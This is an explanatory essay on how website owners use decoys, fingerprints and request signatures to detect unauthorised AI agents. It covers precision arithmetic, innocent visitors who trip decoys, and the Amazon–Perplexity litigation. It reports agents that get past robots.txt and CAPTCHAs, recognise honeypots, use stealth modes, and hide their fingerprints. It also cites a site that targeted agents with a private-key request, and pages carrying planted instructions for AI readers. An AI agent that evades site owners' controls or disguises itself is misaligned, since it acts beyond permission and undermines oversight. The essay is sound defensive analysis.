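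The method can mistake an autonomous agent for one prompted by a person, because an agent that reacts to events will post at irregular times on its own. It can also miss human control, because a person can dictate every word of a post that goes out on schedule. Li checked the text for promotional language and other signs of human involvement, and found no significant connection between these signs and the timing. The two measures may pick up different kinds of human influence, as Li argues, or one of them may not measure it very well. A security flaw had also allowed people to post as any agent, so the account name didn't reliably show who had posted.

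Lu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Topological Collapse of Higher-Order Interactions Bottlenecks Collective Intelligence in AI Agent Societies*, looked for accounts that somebody was running as a group. They checked for unusual traffic, bursts of posts, duplicated text and synchronised posting, and 66.1% of the agents showed at least one of these signs. But independent agents that wake on the same schedule might also appear synchronised, and Li would count their regular timing as a sign of autonomy. Lu and colleagues also found that 35.2% of the agents with profiles had a verified account on X, which they took to indicate a human operator. A verified account shows who registered an agent but doesn't show whether that person decided what it said.

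Agents can also direct people, for example by hiring them through the marketplace RentAHuman.ai. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, examined 303 of its job offers and found that 99 had come through channels meant for software, although a person could have used those channels too. Five of the offers were for manipulating social media, typically at $1 per worker, and one had room for 500 workers. If an agent hired a member of the recipe board to praise a gadget in a decoy thread, the hit would come from a real person whose account had years of ordinary posts.

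### Deceiving members and breaking platform rules

A decoy account deceives everyone who takes it for a person, and most of those people are innocent. The Facebook decoys of Stringhini and colleagues accepted every friend request, so along with spam they collected 68,549 legitimate messages, including some from users who thought they had found a friend. The researchers needed these messages to tell spammers from other users, but the senders did not know that a script was recording them.

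Decoy threads also waste people's time. If each of the recipe board's 50 decoys drew 12 replies, members would have written 600 replies to invented cooks. The harm would be greater on a forum about illness or debt, where members may put real care into an answer. On r/changemyview, a decoy would also break the rule that posters must hold the view they post. Moderators who used one to catch the Zurich accounts would have misled the same users those accounts did, though on a much smaller scale and for a better reason.

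Outsiders who plant decoys may also break a platform's rules. According to La Gatta and colleagues, every major social network bans creating bot accounts, so they ran their experiment on a separate network. Stringhini and colleagues got around the controls that were supposed to stop spammers. They had people solve the CAPTCHAs for their 900 profiles, then had the scripts check the accounts slowly so that the networks wouldn't notice and delete them. Akhtar and colleagues were more restrained. They used one account, obtained ethics approval and never answered the replies.

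The platform itself is in a much better position to run decoys. It can authorise its own accounts, keep them out of friend suggestions, and let them appear in the data it supplies to programs but not on the pages people read. It can also respond to a second or third hit with a CAPTCHA, which an innocent member can solve in a few seconds, instead of a suspension.

The recipe site's owner sets the rules for her own board, so she can tell members that a few threads are tests and close each one after a day with a note of thanks. An agent could read the same notice but would still have to work out which threads were tests.

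## How often decoys accuse the wrong visitor

Every decoy, like the threads on the recipe board, has to be judged against the ratio of innocent visitors to agents. What matters to the visitors it accuses is its precision, the share of hits that come from the kind of visitor the owner is looking for. Precision depends on three numbers:

- p, the base rate, is the share of all visits that come from unauthorised agents.
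- h is the share of those agents' visits that hit the decoy.
- f is the share of all other visits that hit it.

Hits by unauthorised agents make up p·h of all visits, and hits by everyone else make up (1 − p)·f, so

precision = p·h / (p·h + (1 − p)·f).

The figures in this table are illustrative, not measurements. They assume a million visits and a decoy that catches 20% of unauthorised agents.

| p | f | Hits by unauthorised agents | Hits by others | Precision |
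|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01% | 2,000 | 99 | 95% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 2,000 | 990 | 67% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 20 | 100 | 17% |

The first and third rows describe the same decoy on two websites. About one in twenty of the visitors it flags is wrongly accused on one website, compared with five in six on the other, only because unauthorised agents are a hundred times rarer there. A decoy's record on another website is therefore a poor guide to how accurate it will be on the recipe site.

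The base rate can be far lower than in the table. On the server honeypot run by Reworr and Volkov, potential AI agents made up roughly one attempt in a million. Suppose a decoy catches every agent, and only one in a million of the other attempts triggers it by accident. A million attempts then produce about one true hit and one false hit, so precision is about 50%. If the decoy catches only a fifth of the agents, precision falls to 17%. One of the honeypot's detections was probably a person, so errors on this scale are quite possible.

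### Who else opens a hidden page

The owner of the recipe site can lower f if she knows which innocent visitors are likely to reach /pantry/.

Security software is probably the largest group of wrongly accused visitors. Kim and colleagues had to remove 294,362 requests from their data because they came from the university's own vulnerability scanners and similar tools. These requests, equal to about 7.5% of the 3.9 million in the study, came from three network addresses. Vulnerability scanners look for pages that the owner has forgotten, so they are meant to find hidden pages. Some mail filters also open the links in a message to check for malware. If the owner pastes the source code of her home page into a newsletter, including the hidden link, the filters at her readers' workplaces may all visit /pantry/.

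Chat services fetch a page when someone shares its address, to show a title and picture. In the same university data, Skype's preview program made 831 visits and Facebook's made 785, each about 0.1% of the total. These programs don't normally follow links on the page, so they would reach /pantry/ only if somebody shared its address.

Browsers sometimes fetch a page before the user clicks on its link, so that it opens faster. Google's Web Accelerator, released in 2005, did this with "delete" links in some web applications, which erased users' data. Browsers are now more selective, and Chrome labels these requests with a header so that site owners can ignore them. But some tools that owners install to speed up their own sites fetch every link in the visible part of the page, which may include a decoy link in white text on a white background.

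The risk to people who use screen readers depends on how the owner hides the link. If she tells the browser not to display it, a screen reader skips it. If she makes it transparent or moves it off the screen, the screen reader announces it like any other link, and a blind visitor may reasonably open a page called "pantry". Even a low f would be hard to defend if most of the false hits came from disabled people. The owner can mark the link so that screen readers ignore it, but agents that read pages through the same accessibility information will also miss it.

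Fayolle and colleagues list accessibility checkers and uptime monitors, which test whether a site is working, among the legitimate automated visitors. Archive and research crawlers belong on that list too. Common Crawl broke no rule when it entered the Nepenthes maze, and several of the crawler studies described earlier involved crawling other people's websites.

Curious people are harder to count. Someone who wonders how the recipe site works may read its source code, find the link and open it. Grafana Labs employees did much the same when they tried out canary keys, which are more serious decoys.

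Shared and rented network addresses can cause a different error, in which the hit is genuine but the owner blames the wrong party. Mobile networks and offices often put many people behind one address, and a cloud company will rent an address to a new customer after the previous one leaves. Even if 95% of the hits on /pantry/ are genuine, fewer than 95% of the people she blocks by address may deserve it.

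### Testing a decoy on legitimate visitors

The owner can estimate f before she acts on any hits. For the first few weeks she should only log them, then look at visits from sources she can identify by other means, such as logged-in, long-standing members, search crawlers whose addresses are on their operators' lists, and her own uptime monitor. She should also arrange tests with visitors who might not turn up by chance, for example a colleague who uses a screen reader and a few companies with strict mail filters.

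Fayolle and colleagues recorded visits from their own computers as a baseline for legitimate traffic, which is a useful approach. However, they put their test sites at a randomised domain name to keep unsuspecting people away. That is sensible for comparing agents, but it means the sites can't be used to measure how often ordinary visitors touch a decoy.

A test with no hits only puts an upper limit on the rate of false hits. If each legitimate visit hits the decoy with probability f, the chance of no hits in n visits is (1 − f)^n, which falls to 5% when n·f is about 3. So after n visits without a hit, the owner can be 95% confident only that f is below about 3/n. If her friends make 200 visits and never touch the decoy, f could still be 1.5%, and the precision in the table's first row could be as low as 12%. She would need about 30,000 visits without a hit to show that f is below 0.01%,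 and about three million to show that it is below one in a million. The visits also need to come from many different people and programs, since 30,000 visits by ten members mostly show how those ten behave.

The mix of visitors also affects f, the share of legitimate visits that trigger the decoy. If one legitimate visit in a thousand comes from a scanner that follows every link, f is at least 0.1%, even if no person opens the page. Excluding that scanner by its address may improve precision more than redesigning the decoy.

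Once she has a figure for f, she can put a lower limit on precision without knowing p or h. Let H be the share of all visits that hit the decoy, which she can read from her log. False hits are at most f of all visits, so precision is at least 1 − f/H. If H is 0.21% and f is 0.01%, as in the first row, precision is at least 95%. If H is only 0.012%, as in the third row, the lower limit falls to 17%. She therefore needs a lower f to trust the hits on a decoy that is hit less often.

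### Hits that somebody else arranges

Tests on honest visitors don't measure f when someone is using the decoy to frame others. A person who dislikes the recipe site could post the address of /pantry/ on a forum with a promise of free recipes. They could also put it on a busy web page as the address of an image, so that every reader's browser requests it without the reader knowing. If they gave the link to AI assistants, the assistants' developers would look guilty. The log would record these requests accurately, but it would be wrong to blame the visitors for them, just as it is wrong to blame a newsletter's sender when someone else enters spamtrap addresses in its sign-up form.

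The owner can check the referrer, a header that may name the page a visitor came from, but the person who planted the link can suppress it. A stronger defence is to give every visitor a different decoy address that expires after a few minutes. A copied link then soon stops working, and if a visitor opens it from a new network before then, the owner can see that it may have been passed on.

Someone can also frame a crawler's operator by using the crawler's name. False names were rare in the university study, but they would make up a much larger share of hits on a forbidden page. If the real Googlebot obeys the ban and impostors don't, every hit on that page under Googlebot's name comes from an impostor. The site's owner therefore needs to check the visitor's address before blocking the crawler.

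### Visits that a person asked for

To use the formula, the owner must count every visit as authorised or unauthorised, which is hard for user-directed agents. ChatGPT-User, one such agent, made 0.4% of visits in the university data from early 2025. Suppose that user-directed agents make 4,000 of the recipe site's million visits and that 20% of them hit the decoy, which adds 800 hits to the table's first row. For the same log, precision is about 97% if these agents are treated as unauthorised and about 69% if they are treated as authorised, and that choice depends on whose permission counts.

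Amazon holds that the website's permission matters. In September 2026 it said that applications that buy things for customers should "operate openly and respect service provider decisions" about whether to take part. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon compared these applications to food delivery apps, which have the same obligations to restaurants. Amazon had already barred ChatGPT-User, according to Modern Retail (2025), which quotes a consultant as saying the company "doesn't want to just be the back end of the internet".

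Perplexity argues that the user's permission is enough because the user is the visitor. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), it told the court that "the only relevant access to Amazon's servers was by users of the Comet browser". The digital rights group EFF also told the appeals court that users operate the tool. Users may send an agent for their own reasons, such as comparing prices. Perplexity has complained of the "pervasive advertising" that Amazon's customers face, and Amazon has complained that agents bypass its personalised recommendations. Both companies therefore have a commercial interest in how people shop, as well as principled reasons for their positions.

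### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, accusing it of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for someone and for refusing to stop. On 9 March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep Comet's assistant out of customers' Amazon accounts. The court relied on the Power Ventures case, in which the Ninth Circuit had held that a company needed permission from Facebook as well as from Facebook's users. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that the appeals court paused the order before it took effect.

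On 4 August the Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction. Rijo (2026) explains in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* how the judges decided that the user, not Perplexity, had "accessed" Amazon. The federal anti-hacking law applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and the judges took "whoever" to mean a person, not a piece of software. It also mattered that Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly.

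The Ninth Circuit distinguished Power Ventures because its own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook without first passing through a user's machine, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The court also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak, including the concern that the assistant might not choose the best price or product.

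Amazon asked the full court to reconsider and called Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court refused on 10 September, MediaPost reports, but its ruling concerns only a temporary order.

On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint. Constantin reports that Amazon accuses Perplexity in it of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with evidence from Perplexity's own servers. If the disputed statement concerns how Comet connects to Amazon, it could matter a great deal, because the judges based their ruling on that connection. Amazon had also just begun to block Muse, an assistant made by Meta, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse can't see people's passwords.

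Under the ruling, it matters where an agent's browser runs. Cooley warns developers that they run a greater legal risk if their agents don't connect through the user's computer. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, for example, launched with its own virtual computer. If a customer asks Comet and ChatGPT to buy the same frying pan, the customer may be the one accessing the shop when Comet does it, and OpenAI when ChatGPT does. A cloud company's address in the recipe site's log suggests the second arrangement, but an agent in a customer's own browser connects from the same address as the customer.

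Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, thinks that the law should depend on whom the agent was acting for, not where the software runs. Under this proposal, an agent carrying out its user's task would inherit the user's permission, unless the website could show that the developer had used the visit for its own purposes. Wu also notes that Amazon's own agent, "Buy for Me", makes purchases on other retailers' websites. Amazon's terms allow it to close the accounts of customers who send agents, but Wu finds no sign in the court record that it has closed the account of anyone using Comet.

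A website never sees what the user asked the agent to do, but Wu answers that it can examine the agent's requests and obtain the rest through the courts. A hit on /pantry/ would be weak evidence for this purpose, because it might show that an agent strayed from its task, but the agent could have simply misread the page. Planted text would be more useful. If the owner shows one member's agent a page with a unique invented detail, and a chatbot from the agent's developer later repeats that detail to a stranger, the developer has probably kept the page for some purpose beyond the member's request.

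Wu's proposal concerns the anti-hacking law and would still let websites enforce their terms and block automated traffic. The same distinction seems right for decoys. The recipe site's owner can refuse user-directed agents, but she should count their hits separately and not call their users or developers intruders over a rule that both may reasonably think doesn't apply to them.

### What to do after a hit

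The owner's response should depend on how strong the evidence is and how much a mistake would cost the visitor. One workable scale is:

| Evidence | Response | Protection for the innocent |
|---|---|---|
| One hit on a hidden page | Log it | Delete the record after a few weeks |
| A hit and another sign of automation, such as forty pages in two seconds | Show a challenge, such as a CAPTCHA | Don't repeat it during the same visit; offer a version that works with screen readers |
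| Heavy traffic that continues after a failed challenge | Slow the visitor down | Return to normal speed when the traffic falls |
| Use of a canary key, or repeated attempts to get round a refusal | Block the account or session | Let the block expire, and offer an appeal |
| Repeated tests with controls, saved logs and a verified operator | Accuse the operator in public | Ask for a reply first, and publish corrections |

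In the second row of the earlier table, the decoy wrongly flags 990 visits. If each visitor spends ten seconds on a CAPTCHA, they lose less than three hours in total. If the owner blocks them instead, she may turn away 990 legitimate readers. A challenge is therefore reasonable at 67% precision, but a block is not.

A visitor that passes a challenge may still be an agent. Some of the agents that Fayolle and colleagues tested got past every defence in the study, including CAPTCHAs. The challenge is worth using anyway because it takes few resources and lets most innocent people continue quickly.

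Waiting for a second hit can greatly improve precision, but only if the first hit doesn't make the second more likely. Suppose two decoys each catch 20% of unauthorised agents and 0.1% of other visitors. If the hits were independent, 4% of the agents and one in a million of the other visitors would hit both. On the recipe site, that would mean about 400 correct double hits and one false one. But a mail filter that follows one hidden link will usually follow the next, so a second hidden link gives innocent scanners almost no protection. A different kind of evidence, such as an answer in an invisible form field, is better.

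Blocks on network addresses should be short, perhaps a few hours, because the next person to use the address may have no connection with the hit. Blocks on accounts or sessions can last longer. In either case, the refusal page should give a reference number and a way to reach a person that works from the blocked address. The owner can review the log without revealing which page was the decoy. If the visitor may be a user-directed agent, the message should also make sense to the user. Amazon told Muse users that access by "an unauthorized AI agent" violated its conditions, so customers at least knew why the agent had stopped and could do the shopping themselves.

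She should be more cautious about sending a hit to a shared blocklist, since other websites will act on it without seeing her evidence. A public accusation needs the strongest evidence, because people may keep repeating a mistaken one long after she has corrected it, whereas a mistaken block can expire overnight. She should give the operator a chance to explain the records before she publishes, since another company's software may have made the requests, as Perplexity said when Cloudflare accused it.

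## How agents avoid decoys, and what still detects them

The recipe site's owner can respond to an agent only after it touches a decoy, and some agents never will. The agent's operator may have a list of decoys to skip. The agent may not notice the decoy, or may recognise it and avoid it. The operator may also get the recipes from another company, so its own agent never visits the site.

### Removing known decoys from a list

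Many clients of the consultancy Word to the Wise first ask it to remove the spamtraps from their mailing lists. It has no list of traps, so it looks instead for every address whose owner never asked for mail. Spamhaus also advises against hunting for traps, because removing them doesn't fix the underlying problem. A sender that doesn't know which addresses are traps can be sure of avoiding them only by deleting every address it has no permission to use, which is what trap operators want.

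The ban on /pantry/ works similarly. A crawler that obeys robots.txt never fetches the page, so the decoy records no visit, and the owner loses nothing. But an operator that has seen /pantry/ on a list of known decoys can have its crawler skip that page and still take everything else the owner has forbidden.

Such a list is useful only if decoys stay the same or have something in common. Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, built decoys to protect web applications from hacking agents. In one version, the links to decoys always carried a marker with the same name, which an attacker could have learned to avoid. The other version changed the name for every run.

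### Not perceiving the decoy

An agent that works from a picture of the page misses the hidden link to /pantry/ for the same reason that people do.

Simpler programs that don't run a page's scripts never receive decoy links that those scripts add. Fayolle and colleagues left the ordinary ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity assistants out of their tests because these typically download a page without running its scripts. To reach both these assistants and more capable agents, a site owner has to put decoys in several places, as Drosera does with its notices, but people may find the visible ones.

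An agent can also ignore a decoy because it doesn't need it. Some agents ignored planted credentials when an easier route was open.

### Recognising the decoy

Pasquini and colleagues cite a test in which an attack agent identified open-source honeypots in 97% of cases when its prompt described the clues to look for, but in only 19% without that prompt.

Decoys made for a single application may be harder to recognise. In the experiments by Roh and colleagues, two agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 studied each application's code and then designed fake pages and keys, along with hints that led to them. The attackers had instructions to be sceptical of conveniently placed shortcuts. One of them was ARTEX, a free hacking program that criminals and spies were using by late August 2026. ARTEX reported a planted secret as genuine in 30 of the 120 tasks that had decoys. In five of those reports,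 it had labelled another item as a decoy, so an agent can know that a site contains decoys and still fall for one.

When an attacker touched a decoy, the system sent all its later requests to an isolated copy of the application. ARTEX broke into the real application in 20 of 40 tasks without this defence and in none with it, although only 31 of the 40 defended runs were valid. This result can't be attributed to the decoys alone, because the system also redirected attackers whose requests looked like attacks on weak points it had predicted. The system would also have to detect an attacker again if it came back under a new identity.

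Models can also ignore planted instructions. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (Chen, Chen and Karray, 2026) cites two scans that found tens of thousands of web pages with instructions for AI readers. Most of the instructions were crude, and the models tested mostly ignored them.

### Getting the content from someone else

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 agents, notes that some business platforms reach the web through third-party scrapers or search services.

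Reddit alleges that Perplexity obtained its posts this way, through firms that scraped Google's results. The recipe site's log would show only the scraper or the search crawler, and if the scraping or search company already had a copy of the page, the log would show no request at all. Even an invented detail unique to each visitor would identify only whoever fetched the page. Qwen, for example, repeated details that had been served to Googlebot.

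An agent company's servers can also hide which person gave the order, as Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes. Suppose four people use the same assistant and one of them tells it to copy every recipe on a website. If the site's owner blocks the assistant, she blocks all four. Rijo's *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (2026) reports that sites can now act on one account behind a shared agent by using a hashed user ID, a code that stands for the account. Presumably this works only if the agent's company supplies the code.

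### What a decoy with no hits means

Every kind of evasion lowers h, the share of unauthorised agents' visits that hit the decoy. Suppose the owner confirms that 20 of last month's hits came from unauthorised agents. These agents made about 100 visits if h is 20%, but about 1,000 if h is 2%. Her log doesn't show h, so she knows only that the agents made at least 20 visits. Even this lower bound requires confirmed hits, because a raw count includes scanners and curious readers.

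She can learn even less from a month without hits. If agents make 100 independent visits and h is 1%, the chance of no hits is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If every agent knows how to avoid the decoy, the chance is 100%, however many visits they make. An empty log may therefore mean that no agents came or that only careful ones did.

She could send a few agents to the site herself and count how many hit the decoy. That would give her h for those agents, but not for agents whose operators had prepared them to avoid decoys. The agents she catches are also likely to be the careless ones, so a detector trained on them may miss more careful ones.

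### Keeping decoys useful

Changing the decoys regularly makes any list of them outdated, and giving each visitor a different decoy keeps operators from usefully sharing what they find. This needn't be expensive. Planning a set of decoys for one application cost Roh and colleagues a median of $2.00 to $2.40 and took 7 to 16 minutes. Their system filled in new fake values for each run and automatically checked that no decoy address existed on the real application.

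Keeping a decoy secret also affects how its owner responds, because blocking an attacker immediately would reveal the decoy. Roh and colleagues instead let the attacker continue on the copy, where its exploits often still worked.

An agent that tries to avoid decoys must spend time checking each link or key, and if it skips everything suspicious, it will miss some real pages. In Tracebit's experiment, merely mentioning decoys greatly reduced the share of agents that took over the system. Fayolle and colleagues point out that agents already cost more to run than simple scrapers, because they need advanced models and full browsers. They think this limits large-scale use to well-funded operators for now, but expect the cost gap to narrow.

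Realistic decoys are harder to recognise, but they also catch more innocent people. Suppose the recipe site has a million visits, 1% of them by unauthorised agents. These figures are again illustrative:

| Decoy | Agents' visits that hit it | Other visits that hit it | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden link to a page of nonsense | 5%, or 500 | 0.01%, or 99 | 83% |
| Visible link to a plausible recipe | 40%, or 4,000 | 0.5%, or 4,950 | 45% |

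The realistic decoy catches eight times as many agents, but most of its hits come from innocent visitors. Email traps at misspelt domains have the same trade-off.

A decoy that ordinary visitors never see, such as a canary key in a private file, largely avoids the trade-off and can look entirely genuine.

### Recognising agents by their fingerprints

The owner can also examine the fingerprints of visitors that never touch a decoy. A fingerprint is a combination of technical traits, such as browser version and screen size, that helps identify the software behind a visit. Fayolle and colleagues tested how well fingerprints and existing defences work against agents.

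The researchers set up one undefended website and nine with different defences. Between 28 January and 24 February 2026, they sent six agents to the sites: OpenClaw, Claude for Chrome, Crawl4AI, BrowserUse, ChatGPT Agent and Skyvern. For comparison, they sent three simple scrapers and three programs that control a browser from a script, and visited the sites themselves in Chrome and Firefox. The final data covered 1,383 visits.

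The researchers ran some agents with several models or settings, making 16 set-ups in all. The table shows how many of each kind of visitor got through.

| Defence | Simple scrapers (of 3) | Scripted browsers (of 3) | Agent set-ups (of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | 2 | 3 | 16 |
| Blocking by declared name | 2 | 3 | 16 |
| Anubis, which makes the visitor's computer do a calculation | 0 | 3 | 16 |
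| Turnstile, Cloudflare's automatic browser check | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Cloudflare's bot-blocking settings | 3 | 3 | 13 |
| reCAPTCHA v3, which scores visitors without a puzzle | 0 | 3 | 10 |
| Prosopo, a CAPTCHA | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| robots.txt, name blocking, Prosopo and Anubis | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| robots.txt, name blocking, Turnstile and Cloudflare's settings | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Several defences stopped every simple scraper but let in most of the agents. OpenClaw passed all nine with either of its models, as did Claude for Chrome with Sonnet 4.5. With Opus 4.5, Claude for Chrome found the right place to click on the Prosopo CAPTCHA but failed to click it. These models date from 2025, so current agents would probably do better. Cloudflare's bot-blocking settings may work better than they did in this test, because they acted only on traffic from known data centres and many of the test visits came from a university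 network.

Fingerprints separated the visitors much better. Leaving out the simple scrapers, the researchers trained software on 80% of the fingerprints and had it identify the tool or human visitor behind each of the other 20%. It was right 60% of the time using only the network address, 45% using only the way the visitor set up its encrypted connection, and 81% using both. Browser traits alone gave 93%, and all three layers together gave 99.3%.

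Agents that run in the cloud were the easiest to identify. ChatGPT Agent, for instance, always had the same screen size, which no other tool in the study shared. An agent on the user's own computer has the user's network address and often the same type of connection as the user's browser, so only its browser traits can identify it.

Settings meant to disguise an agent often made it easier to spot. In stealth mode, Crawl4AI reported a browser permission value that real browsers don't use. BrowserUse normally connected through home internet addresses, but in stealth mode 98% of its visits came from addresses that a reputation service had flagged for abuse.

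The recipe site's owner can't tell from the 99.3% figure how often she would mistake a real customer for an agent, because all the human visits came from the researchers' two Linux computers, while her customers use phones, old tablets and unusual browsers. The software was also trained on examples of every tool it had to identify. Several of those tools changed noticeably during the four-month study, so the software would need retraining as agents change, much as decoys need replacing.

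Some agents may have a good reason to hide their fingerprints. For *A Whole New World* (2025), Zychlinski built a website that recognised AI agents and showed only them a page asking for a private key. The attack worked on all three models in a small test. Zychlinski suggests that agents vary their fingerprints to blend in with people, which would protect users from such websites but also make unauthorised agents harder to detect.

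### Agents that sign their requests

Web Bot Auth, the signing scheme mentioned earlier, lets an agent prove who sent it, so website owners don't have to guess. The operator keeps a private key and publishes the matching public key at a web address. The agent signs each request with the private key, and the recipe site's server fetches the public key to check the signature. The signature also covers the site's name and expires after a set time, which limits reuse by anyone who copies it.

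A valid signature shows only that someone with the private key signed the request. It doesn't show whether the agent is harmless or has permission, according to the draft standard, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026). An operator with a bad reputation can also start again under a new web address. A signature doesn't show that a language model is involved either, since a script can use the same identity (*Proof-of-Agentness*, 2026).

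*Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Cloudflare proposed Web Bot Auth, a scheme for agents to sign their requests, in May 2025. It also reports that a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, adopted the draft on 1 September 2026. Of the 30 agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests, and six presented themselves much like ordinary Chrome users.

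Other large companies have since begun to sign their agents' requests. On 4 May 2026, Google published instructions for checking its signatures, according to its *Changelog*. But Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* warns that only some of its agents' requests are signed, and advises site owners to keep checking network addresses. Around 12 October, Meta began signing some requests from Muse, the assistant that Amazon accused of not identifying itself. Rijo (2026), in *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test*, reports that the security company DataDome, which noticed the change, still sees few signed requests from Meta and says that fingerprinting remains necessary.

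Many websites turn away declared agents, which gives operators a reason not to declare theirs. Chen and colleagues sent 10,000 popular sites requests that differed only in the name of the visiting software. About 21% of the sites refused requests labelled ChatGPT-User but accepted the same requests labelled Chrome. Only 0.5% refused them when they were labelled Firefox.

However, the researchers' visitor gave a false name, so a site that checked its network address was right to refuse it. When the researchers sent Anthropic's real fetcher, which uses a published address, it received 77% of the pages that sites had refused to the imitation. An agent that can prove its name therefore avoids much of the penalty for giving it, which should encourage honest operators to sign their requests.

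If a signed agent fetches /pantry/, the owner knows which operator's key signed the request and can ask that operator for an explanation. A missing signature isn't evidence of evasion, because most requests, including those from people, are unsigned. For unsigned visitors, she still has to rely on decoys and fingerprints.
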